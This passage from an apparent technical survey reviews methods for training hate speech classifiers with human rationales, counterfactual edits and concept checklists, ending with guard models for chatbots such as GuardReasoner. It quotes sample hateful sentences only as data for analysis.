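| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 69.7% | 10.6% |
| Sampled occlusion penalty, weak | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Sampled occlusion penalty, strong | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

The strong sampled penalty more than halved the false alarms, and the drop in F1 was within the noise. On a second training set, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, it lowered the false alarm rate from 7.7% to 4.6%. The articles don't measure missed hate speech, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score perfectly on them. Removing the names worked about as well on the articles but made the classifier miss more of the hateful Gab posts.

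A small example shows why the sampled penalty might work better. Let s be 1 if a post names a group and d be 1 if it contains a demeaning phrase. Suppose the classifier has learned a sensible rule, f = 4sd − 2. For "Muslims are vermin", masking the name changes the score from 2 to −2, so the occlusion attribution is 4 and the ordinary penalty is its square, 16, even though the rule is a good one. The sampled penalty averages the attribution over contexts first. If only one sampled context in ten is demeaning, the average is 0.4 and its square is 0.16. A classifier whose score changes by 4 when the name is masked in any context still gets the full penalty of 16. This fits the table, where the ordinary occlusion penalty has a lower F1 than the sampled penalty of the same strength.

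The sampled penalty's effect depends heavily on the list of terms. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) retested the penalty on other data in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. With a complete list, it raised the subgroup AUC on template sentences about women from 0.71 to 0.78, but with terms missing it lowered the AUC to 0.69. On a set of tweets about many groups, the penalty lowered the subgroup AUC from 0.69 to 0.56.

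They propose a penalty that needs no list. Let aᵢⱼ be the attention from word i to word j. Training rewards a high entropy, −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ, for each word i, so each word's representation has to draw on many others. The subgroup AUC reached 0.80 on the sentences about women and 0.74 on those about many groups. This suggests that spreading attention can reduce the fault without human rationales, whereas highlights concentrate attention on a few words. But the classifier's ranking of sentences improved more than its decisions about which were hateful. On the sentences about many groups, half of which were hateful, its weighted F1 was 40, compared with 50 for plain BERT and 33 for a classifier that labels everything hateful.

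### Guiding attention on HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT's last-layer attention to match the words annotators highlighted. "Overlap" in the table below is an F1 score that counts a match when more than half of the words selected by either the model or people were selected by both. The last two rows come from *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022), which repeated the experiment with different weights λ on the attention loss.

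| Training | Macro F1 | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.130 |
| Attention guided, λ = 100 | 0.687 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.120 |
| Repeat, λ = 100 | 0.682 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 | 0.142 |
| Repeat, λ = 0.001 | 0.669 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.790 | 0.137 |

Highlights seem to help in the first two rows, where all three identity-term measures improved. Mathew and colleagues attribute this to the community terms within the highlights. But overlap with those highlights fell slightly, which is odd for a model trained to match them.

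The repeat casts more doubt on this explanation. At the original weight, the subgroup AUC was no better than that of the plain BERT in the first row. It was highest at λ = 0.001, where the attention loss has almost no influence. Larger weights brought attention closer to the human highlights, but the subgroup AUC got worse. AUPRC, a plausibility score that reaches 1 when every highlighted word gets more attention than every unhighlighted word, rose from 0.685 at the smallest weight to 0.868 at the largest. Mehra and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so the differences in both studies may be partly chance.

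*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) computes a recurrent network's attention weights with a second recurrent layer, because neighbouring words in the earlier model often got very different weights. The paper reports better detection and less bias, again on HateXplain.

### Predicting the highlights first

Mathew and colleagues' attention targets can be the same for a hateful post as for a harmless one, a flaw that is worst for indirect hate. Annotators often highlight nearly all of a hateful post that contains no abusive word. If they highlight all five words of such a post, each word gets a target of 0.20, the same as in a harmless five-word post.

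Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, avoid this by giving each word its own yes-or-no target. Their method, masked rationale prediction, has two stages:

1. BERT receives a post together with the human marks on about half of its words, and learns to predict the hidden marks. For "Muslims are vermin", it might see that "Muslims" and "are" are unmarked and have to predict the mark on "vermin". In harmless posts, every word counts as unmarked.
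2. The same network then trains on the labels as usual, without any marks.

They also trained a control that first learned to predict hidden words instead of hidden marks, so it used the same posts but no human rationales. The first row repeats the result of Mathew and colleagues.

| First stage | Macro F1 | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
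| Predict hidden words | 0.675 | 0.790 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| Predict all the marks | 0.693 | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.848 |
| Predict half the marks, given the rest | 0.699 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |

The control achieved about half of the full method's gain in subgroup and BNSP AUC, so highlights aren't needed for much of that gain. However, its BPSN AUC fell, meaning harmless posts about a group ranked higher among toxic ones. The full method scored 7 points higher than the control on this measure, which is the best evidence on HateXplain that highlights can reduce false alarms.

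It still doesn't show that the position of the marks matters. Only toxic posts have marks, so a network that learns to predict the marks also learns which posts are toxic, which amounts to an extra round of training on the labels. A first stage with randomly placed marks on the toxic posts would separate the two effects, but Kim and colleagues did not run one.

### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, returned to guiding attention, with a method called Supervised Rational Attention. It guides a single attention head in one of BERT's upper layers. Let aᵢ be that head's attention from the summary token to word i, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, and let rᵢ be 1 if at least half of the annotators highlighted the word and 0 otherwise. For a post of L words,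 the loss is

ℓ = ℓ_CE + α · (1/L) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where ℓ_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts that have highlights. It is lowest when the marked words share all the attention equally.

With α = 10, overlap with the human highlights reached 0.539, compared with 0.120 for the earlier guided BERT. Macro F1 was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for plain BERT, and the subgroup AUC was 0.714, compared with 0.762. At first sight, the classifier became much better at identifying the words people had highlighted, hardly better at classifying posts overall, and worse at classifying posts about social groups.

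The drop in subgroup AUC is misleading, however, because the older figures come from other researchers' training runs. Eilertsen and colleagues also trained their own model without the attention loss, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Weight α | Macro F1 | Overlap | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.819 |
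| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.820 |

The subgroup AUC was already low without the loss, so the loss did not cause the gap. It did not help either, since no identity-term measure moved by more than half a point even though overlap rose almost thirtyfold.

One plausible explanation is that the model's evidence barely changed. BERT has 144 attention heads, and this loss constrains only one, so information about a group's name can reach the prediction through the others. In earlier experiments with film reviews, guidance likewise changed the guided attention and little else. Another plausible explanation is that the model did learn to rely on the highlighted words, but these include the names and slurs behind the false alarms. The published measures can't distinguish between these explanations. Removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.42, about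 the same as the 0.45 reported for plain BERT, so there is no sign that the new attention is more faithful.

Shifting a model's attention may not correct its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and annotators labelled it hateful. After guidance, the model's attention moved to the comparison, and its estimated probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%. But it still gave "offensive" a probability of 60%, so its answer remained wrong.

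Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the experiment on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese about Brazilian politicians. Overlap again rose steeply, from 0 to about 0.7, and macro F1 stayed near 0.91. The subgroup AUC fell as the guidance got stronger, from 0.920 at α = 0.05 to 0.869 at α = 20. The test set has only about 700 comments, so these values are rough, but they don't support the idea that closer agreement with highlights makes a classifier fairer.

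### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Moderators may use a model's attributions to review its decisions, so it matters whether those attributions are equally good for every group. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) examined this in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They computed AUPRC between the human highlights and each model's integrated gradients, averaged the scores within each of eight target groups, and measured the gap between the best and worst groups. For BERT, the average was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees.

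They then trained RoBERTa with an added loss for predicting the highlighted words. They also added an adversary, a small classifier trained to predict the target group from RoBERTa's internal representation, and trained RoBERTa to make that prediction fail.

| Training | Macro F1 | AUPRC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and highlights | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
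| Labels and adversary | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Highlights improved the average fit but hardly narrowed the gap. The adversary did most of that, without using any highlights.

These figures need caution because some of the paper's tables disagree. The gap for BERT is listed as 0.08, but the group scores imply 0.11, and RoBERTa trained on labels alone has a macro F1 of 0.691 in one table and 0.724 in another. The group comparison covers 27,566 post-group pairs, far more than the roughly 2,000 held-out posts could supply, so it must include training posts. AUPRC also depends on how much text people marked. Random attributions score roughly the share of highlighted words, so a group whose posts have more of their text highlighted would score better even if the explanations were no better. Talukdar and colleagues warn that the estimates for small groups,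 such as refugees, are less reliable.

### Which studies used a second dataset

| Study | Human reason | Training data | Tests beyond held-out posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Avci | Word list | Wikipedia comments | Template sentences |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Word list | Gab; Stormfront | News articles, all assumed harmless |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Word list or none | Three sets of tweets and similar posts | Template sentences |
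| Mathew and colleagues | Highlights | HateXplain | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Highlights | HateXplain | None |
| Mehra and colleagues | Highlights | HateXplain | None |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Highlights | HateXplain; HateBRXplain | None |
| Tchuente Mondjo | Highlights | HateXplain | None |
| Talukdar and colleagues | Highlights | HateXplain | None |

Eilertsen and colleagues used two datasets but tested each model only on the one it was trained on. None of the six highlight studies tested a classifier on posts from another source, so they provide little evidence about robustness. The word-list studies did test on other kinds of text, but they used news articles and template sentences, which are not what a moderation system mostly handles.

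### When a highlighted word is a poor reason

In HateXplain, the three most common content words in the hateful highlights occur in 30% of hateful posts, and the three most common in the offensive highlights occur in 47% of offensive posts. These words are mostly slurs, insults and names of groups. Each may be a good reason for the label in the post where someone marked it, but a classifier trained on the marks learns to associate the word with the label in general.

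Eilertsen and colleagues describe a post whose writer affectionately calls a friend by a reclaimed slur. Their guided model put 99% of the selected head's attention on the slur and still correctly classified the post as normal. They see this as a success, but the attention is a confusing explanation of the decision. A moderator would see the slur highlighted as the reason for leaving the post up, when the actual reason is the friendly context. The head seems to have learned to find words that annotators often mark, whatever the post's label.

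Hiding the group names doesn't solve the problem. When Mehra and colleagues masked them in the training posts, the subgroup AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.730 and the BPSN AUC from 0.713 to 0.703. Their explanation is that a phrase like "we must get rid of them" is harmless if it refers to mosquitoes and hateful if it refers to Muslims, so a model that can't see the name may learn that the phrase itself is toxic. The label depends on the phrase and the name together, and highlighting words can't express that.

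Highlights are also poor at separating kinds of abuse. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves offensive posts out of its main HateXplain experiments because the offensive and hate speech classes, along with their highlights, are confounded. The same insult can be a reason for either label, depending on whom it targets.

Agreement on HateXplain is low for both labels and highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for its labels and 0.49 for its highlights, compared with 0.75 and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, which two experts annotated. Two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain test posts that the guided model of Eilertsen and colleagues seemed to have misclassified, and they considered 335 of the labels doubtful. Excluding those 335 posts raised macro F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. Any model's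 score would improve if only posts it got wrong were removed, but the number of doubtful labels still suggests a limit on how much a model can learn from the highlights.

Some hateful posts have no suitable words to mark. Kennedy and colleagues cite a post that reports that Donald Trump faced criticism for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was "simply speaking the truth". The post quotes the insult, as many harmless news reports do. The endorsement makes the post hateful, but highlighting it would train a classifier to treat "speaking the truth" as evidence of hate.

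## Hate speech classifiers trained on edited examples or concepts

Some hateful posts, such as one that quotes an insult and then endorses it, have no good word to highlight. An editor could change the endorsement to an objection and leave the quotation alone. A concept list could include whether the writer endorses the quoted words. Researchers have tried both approaches on harmful language. Some of them tested their classifiers on posts from other sources, which the researchers who used highlights did not do.

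### HateCheck

Several of these studies use HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. The suite has 3,728 short constructed cases covering 29 abilities, an approach borrowed from software testing, where developers check one function at a time. The abilities include recognizing harmless words spelled like slurs, and handling negation, as in "Muslims are not vermin", and counter-speech, which quotes hate to condemn it. Some cases swap one group's name for another.

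A classifier that treats group names as a sign of hate will fail on many of the harmless cases in HateCheck. This can be hard to see in the overall score, because 2,563 of the cases are hateful and only 1,165 are harmless. A classifier that flagged everything would have a macro F1 of 0.41 and a false positive rate of 100%. HateCheck's makers also chose how many cases of each kind to include, so error rates on it do not estimate those on a real platform.

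### Fewer misses and more false alarms

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained BERT and logistic regression models to detect sexism or hate speech. They trained each model once on original posts and once on a mix of originals and human edits. Edits made up a quarter of the sexism mix and about half of the hate speech mix. The sexism edits all turned sexist posts into harmless ones.

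The tests contained no edits. One used tweets from other datasets that contain a gendered word (2,224 tweets, for sexism) or an identity term (1,490 tweets, for hate speech). The other was HateCheck, from which the sexism classifiers got only the 509 cases about women. Each cell shows the result without edits, then with them:

| Task and test | Model | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Share of harmful posts missed |
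|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, tweets | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
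| Hate speech, tweets | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |

Macro F1 rose in all eight comparisons, but the false positive rate also rose in seven of them. The BERT sexism classifier wrongly flagged 37% of harmless tweets containing gendered words, up from 16%, even though its F1 improved.

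Part of the change is that the classifiers flag more. On the sexism tweets, BERT flagged 27% of all tweets when trained without edited examples and 53% when trained with them. It also got better at telling sexist tweets from harmless ones, as the gap between the shares it flagged of each grew from 20 to 30 percentage points. On HateCheck's cases about women, however, that gap went from 11 points to 10. The higher F1 there came entirely from flagging more cases in a test where 73% of cases are sexist. A platform could raise the cut-off for flagging to avoid some false alarms, but it would then miss more sexism. These error rates describe only one cut-off.

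The exception is BERT's hate speech result on HateCheck, where both kinds of error fell sharply. Sen and colleagues found that the cases only the model trained with edits got right included statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed words that express emotion, so the model had seen many pairs in which the feeling changed but the group stayed the same.

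Another possible reason is that Vidgen and Waseem helped build both HateCheck and the hate speech training data, so the two collections may be similar in style. On real tweets, the same model's false positive rate rose from 36% to 43%.

### Editing the group or editing the insult

Sen and colleagues divide edits into two types. A construct-driven edit changes words that indicate the "construct", here sexism or hate speech, which in practice means gendered words and the names of groups. A construct-agnostic edit makes a more general change, such as adding a negation. The researchers sorted the edits automatically using word lists.

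The difference matters because a classifier learns from whatever changes within a pair. In one construct-driven edit, a person made a sexist tweet harmless by changing "a Woman's role" to "a coworker's role". The label is right, but the classifier learns from the pair that "Woman" made the tweet sexist.

For example, suppose a linear SVM is trained on only two sentences, "Muslims are vermin", labelled hateful, and the construct-driven edit "Wasps are vermin", labelled harmless. The smallest weights that separate them by the required margin are 1 for "Muslims", −1 for "wasps" and 0 for "vermin". The SVM then gives "Muslims are kind" a score of 1 and flags it as hateful.

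Adding a second edit, "Muslims are neighbours", also labelled harmless, changes the weights to 1 for "Muslims", 1 for "vermin", −1 for "wasps" and −1 for "neighbours", with an offset of −1. "Muslims are vermin" still scores 1, but "Muslims are kind" now scores 0, which is on the boundary. The name counts as evidence only together with something else, which is roughly what the definition of hate speech requires. Either type of edit alone would have taught the SVM to rely on only half of the reason.

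Sen and colleagues tested this by training BERT on one type of edit or on equal parts of both. They had too few edits of some types to make them half of the training data, so edits made up only 20%. On HateCheck, the models trained on construct-driven edits had the highest false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the extra false positives did not come with a higher F1, and training on mixed edits reduced them without lowering F1. On the tweets, the ranking of the types was less clear.

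Construct-driven edits are often easier to produce, so editors without further instructions may write mostly those. A developer could ask for two edits of each hateful post, one that removes only the hostility and one that removes only the reference to the group.

### Letting language models write the edits

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with those of three automatic editors: Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (an open instruction-following model with 0.8 billion parameters) and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same amount of data for each source of edits. The edits made up half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. They tested all the classifiers on HateCheck, the hate speech classifiers on four other hate speech datasets, and the sexism classifiers on three other sexism datasets.

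The classifier trained with human edits did best on hate speech from other sources, and the one trained with a mix of human and machine edits did best on sexism. ChatGPT's edits worked almost as well as human ones, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results. Human edits lowered scores on posts from the training source, so a developer who tested only on such posts would have rejected the edits.

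The main problem was that the automatic editors often failed to change the label a sentence deserved. Two of the researchers judged 100 edits from each editor for each task, without seeing the originals. Overall, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had the wrong label. ChatGPT failed on 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits, which implies that the other two editors averaged about 79% and 84%. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", and the sentence went into the training data as "non-sexist".

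For sexism, Flan-T5 changed an average of 2.6 words per post and people changed 2.4, but people chose better words. Sen and colleagues say that the weaker editors changed too little, but the number of words changed doesn't explain Flan-T5's weaker edits here. ChatGPT changed 11.6 words per post, which makes its edits less like minimal pairs and more like new examples.

They also measured how easily a trained classifier could infer each edit's label from the text, and they treated the hardest edits as probable labelling mistakes. One of the five hardest sexism edits was "women sportscasters don't bug me", labelled "non-sexist", which looks right. It may have been hard to classify because the classifier still treated "women" as a sign of sexism. If so, filtering out hard edits would discard some of the most useful ones.

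Low cost is a strong argument for automatic editing. ChatGPT wrote three edits for each of about 13,500 posts and labelled all the test data for $162 in total. At the $0.65 per edit that Kaushik and colleagues paid, one human edit of each post would have cost about $8,800. Checking the labels, which Sen and colleagues conclude is necessary, would add to the cost of automatic editing.

In the same experiment, ChatGPT, given instructions and a few examples, often labelled the test posts better than the fine-tuned classifiers did, which raises the question of whether a separate classifier is needed. However, it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its launch, so it may have seen the older datasets in training.

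### Refusals labelled as hate

Balanced training data for hate speech also need edits from harmless to hateful, and ChatGPT sometimes refused to write them. Sen and colleagues removed refusals by searching for the phrase "As a language model", but many refusals used other words and stayed in the data as examples of hate speech. Four of the five hate speech edits that were hardest for the classifier were refusals, including one that called for "kindness, respect, and empathy".

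The refusals were also inconsistent, since ChatGPT complied with the same instructions on other posts. Its edits were repetitive. All five of the easiest hate speech edits contain the word "filthy", which a classifier could learn to use as a shortcut for detecting machine-written hate. One of them is labeled "hate" even though it only calls the coronavirus a filthy disease and attacks no group of people.

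These results come from models that are long out of date. Current models would probably change the label more reliably, but whether a model refuses depends on its maker's policy as well as its ability. If a model edits hateful posts to make them harmless but refuses to do the reverse, a classifier could again use signs of editing as a shortcut for "not hateful".

### Concept models without human concept labels

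Having people label the concepts in every post would be expensive, so three recent models avoid it. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević et al., 2025) uses adjectives as concepts and has a language model score them. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles et al., 2026) has a language model answer ten questions about each post. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026), the classifier learns its own concepts, which are named afterwards.

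| Study | Concepts | What labels them | Score on the training source | Score on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues | Adjectives chosen by social scientists | Llama 3.1 8B | Macro F1 of 0.58 to 0.78 on five datasets | – |
| Girón and colleagues | Ten yes-or-no questions | Eight models; Mistral 24B shown here | AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 | AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | Learned in training | Nothing; language models name them later | AUC of 0.97, F1 of 0.71 | – |

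The rows can't be ranked because their tasks and measures differ. Only the second study tests whether concepts make a classifier more robust on new data.

### Adjectives as concepts

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues started with terms that other researchers had used to describe hate speech and counter-speech, such as "derogatory", "sexist" and "conciliatory", and worked with social scientists to extend the list. For each adjective, they asked Llama whether it described the text. They used the probability that the answer begins with "yes" as the concept score, which avoids the randomness of sampled answers.

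If v is the list of scores for a text, the classifier first computes

z = σ(Wv) ⊙ v

where W is a learned table of weights and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This gate turns down adjectives that don't help with the text at hand. A small network then predicts the label from z. The trainable part has only 76,000 parameters.

This classifier averaged a macro F1 of 0.685 over the five datasets. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 560 million parameters, reached 0.713 after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama itself averaged only 0.42 when prompted for the label directly, though it had no training examples.

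Some of the adjectives are hardly simpler than the label. When the task was to detect offensive language in German tweets, shuffling the scores for "insulting" lowered macro F1 by 0.037, while shuffling the scores for any other single adjective made little difference. If Llama uses a shortcut to decide whether a tweet is insulting, the classifier inherits that shortcut, and its explanation will still look sensible.

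A score can also describe the wrong text. In one example, the classifier judged a crude, abusive reply to a sexist comment. Its top ten adjectives for the reply included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the original comment.

Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated the adjectives behind predictions about types of counter-speech, judging 42% relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. Such ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show whether the adjectives are free of shortcuts.

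### Turning down the sensitivity to group names

Ranjbar and colleagues attach small modules to several layers of ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT. Each module reduces the layer's representation to a short list of numbers, one for each concept, and the classifier predicts toxicity from those numbers alone. Extra loss terms penalize the model for using many concepts or duplicating them. Afterwards, two language models each propose a name for every concept based on the phrases that activate it, and a third picks one of the two names. Some of the names were still vague or misleading.

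On Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments, the classifier had an F1 of 0.708 for toxicity, compared with 0.716 for ordinary fine-tuning. The classifier does use its concepts. On toxic comments, removing the ten or so most supportive concepts lowered the predicted probability by 0.35, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.003.

This design does not prevent the concepts from including group names. The researchers therefore froze the trained classifier and learned a multiplier for each concept, so nobody had to choose which concepts to suppress. The training objective favoured multipliers that preserved the original predictions, reduced false alarms on comments about groups, and made the score change less when the group's name changed.

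| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for toxicity | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Average change in the logit when the group's name changes | 0.448 | 0.236 |

Harmless comments about groups now rank lower, but so does abuse of those groups, and the subgroup AUC hardly changed. This would be expected if the multipliers lowered the scores of all comments that mention a group. The classifier is less sensitive to group names but no better at separating abuse of a group from harmless comments about it.

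### Ten questions and a decision tree

Girón and colleagues took their questions from the hate speech definitions of bodies such as the United Nations and platforms such as Meta and YouTube:

1. Does the text target someone because of a protected characteristic, such as religion?
2. Is it derogatory about that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanize or demonize a group?
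5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, instead of quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

A language model answers each of the ten questions in a separate query, without seeing its other answers. Each query includes a short explanation of the question and some worked examples. The model is not asked whether the post is hate speech. Instead, a decision tree classifies the post based on the ten answers. Girón and colleagues fit the tree to a dataset's existing labels, so the method still needs hate speech labels but doesn't need concept labels.

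They trained on three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain, and posts from the Stormfront forum. They tested each classifier on the other two, on HateCheck and on ETHOS, a small set of social media posts. The comparison is with the same language model fine-tuned on the labels in the usual way. The table shows AUC for two of the eight models, with the average over the other datasets in the "elsewhere" columns:

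| Model and training data | Checklist, same source | Checklist, elsewhere | Fine-tuned, same source | Fine-tuned, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| Mistral 24B, HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.901 | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| Mistral 24B, Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 27B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
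| Gemma 27B, HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.883 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 27B, Stormfront | 0.900 | 0.846 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

For five of the eight models, the checklist's average AUC on other datasets varies less with the choice of training data than the fine-tuned model's does, especially for Mistral 24B. It varies more for the remaining three, including Gemma 27B. The checklist most clearly outperforms the fine-tuned model with Mistral on HateXplain, though the fine-tuned model's score of 0.658 may partly reflect a bad training run, since Gemma reached 0.864 on the same data.

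Across all eight models and three training sets, fine-tuning had the higher AUC on other datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons, and the checklist in 8. Fine-tuning was better for all eight models trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest training set. Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as consistently more robust, because they also divide each classifier's score on other datasets by its score on the training source. This ratio favours classifiers that score poorly on their training source. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist with Llama 1B had an average ratio of 108% and an AUC of 0.684 on other datasets, while the fine-tuned Llama 1B had a ratio of 99% and an AUC of 0.851.

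The checklist did much better than asking the same model directly whether a post is hate speech. For Mistral 24B, AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. Some of that gain may come from the worked examples and the tree's training labels, which the direct question lacked.

Small encoders generalized worst to new data. BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain scored 0.866 on held-out posts and 0.688 on other data. Nobody has tested whether training on the highlights would narrow that gap.

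### Following a new policy

A platform could write the final rule by hand instead of learning a tree. One possible rule flags a post if it targets a protected group, the writer endorses the message, and the post dehumanizes the group, threatens it or incites violence:

flag = target AND endorsed AND (dehumanizes OR threatens OR incites)

The rule misses "Drive the Muslims out" because the post calls for exclusion, which is not one of the three things the rule lists. A platform that bans calls for exclusion can add "OR excludes" inside the brackets, and the rule will then catch the post without any new labels or retraining.

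Changing the meaning of a question takes more work. The first question's instructions say that occupation is not a protected characteristic, so a platform that decided to protect journalists would have to rewrite the question and ask it about every post again. It would still need no new human labels for training, though it would need some to check that the new version works.

Girón and colleagues used a learned tree and did not test handwritten rules. They reasoned that datasets follow different and often unstated definitions, so a fixed rule would conflict with some of them. This is a good reason when the goal is to match a dataset's labels, but a platform with a written policy already has a definition to apply.

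### When the answers are wrong

A rule can only be as good as the answers it combines. Girón and colleagues present several posts on which the checklist disagrees with the dataset's label, and mostly blame the annotators. One post, which annotators had labelled not hateful, contains the variant of a racial slur that, as Mathew and colleagues noted, many African Americans use in everyday conversation. Mistral answered that the post used a slur, endorsed it and dehumanized a group, so the tree flagged it. Girón and colleagues call the label a clear mistake, but Mistral's answers may be wrong instead. If so, splitting the decision into questions did not prevent a familiar false positive, because the same error occurred in the answers.

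In another case, Mistral marked a violent song lyric as a quotation, and the tree classified the lyric as not hateful. The tree's confidence was only 0.51, which means the training posts that reached the same point in the tree were split almost evenly between the two labels.

Refusals cause errors here as well. If a model declines to answer or uses the wrong format, the researchers add the opening of an answer to its text and check whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable as the next word. This always produces an answer, but it may be unreliable if the model has just refused to discuss the post. Very small models do poorly at the whole task. With Llama 1B, the checklist's AUC on other sources was between 0.57 and 0.68.

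Errors also accumulate across questions. Suppose errors are independent, and a model answers the target and endorsement questions correctly 95% of the time each and recognizes a call for exclusion 90% of the time. The handwritten rule then catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 81%, of posts whose only offence is a call for exclusion. Each alternative inside the brackets also adds another chance of a false "yes". If each wrongly gets a "yes" on 3% of harmless posts, three of them produce at least one false "yes" on 8.7% of such posts, and adding the exclusion question raises that to 11.5%. Not all of these become false alarms, because the post must also pass the questions about target and endorsement. But a harmless post in which someone sincerely describes their own religion or sexuality could easily pass both.

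## Chatbot guard models trained on written explanations

Companies that run chatbots often use guard models, which are harm classifiers that read each prompt before the chatbot answers, and often each response before the user sees it. Many guard models are language models themselves. Meta's Llama Guard (2023), for example, has about 7 billion parameters and writes its verdict as text. Developers can easily train such a model to give a reason first by putting an explanation before the verdict in each training example. Training is otherwise unchanged, with no attribution method or extra loss term. A larger language model usually writes the explanations, which costs less than having people write them.

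An explanation can express things that a highlight can't, such as that "kill" in a prompt refers to stopping a program. But its connection to the verdict is looser. If x is the prompt, r the explanation and y the verdict, the model computes

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The guard can still read the whole prompt, unlike the classifier in an extract-then-classify model, so its verdict can depend on the prompt alone. It might label "How do I kill a Python process?" safe because "Python" almost always occurs in safe training prompts, and still write a sensible explanation about software. Similarly, a classifier trained with attention guidance can keep using the evidence it relied on before.

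### How GuardReasoner learns to explain

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, started from WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, four datasets that had labels but no explanations. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and asked it for the reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each. GPT-4o wrote its explanations after seeing the labels, so they are justifications, like those of the e-SNLI workers.

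Training has two stages. In the first, a Llama model learns to write the explanation and then three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. The loss is −log p(r, y | x). A typical output has about 250 tokens, of which the verdicts take up about 20, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the explanation.

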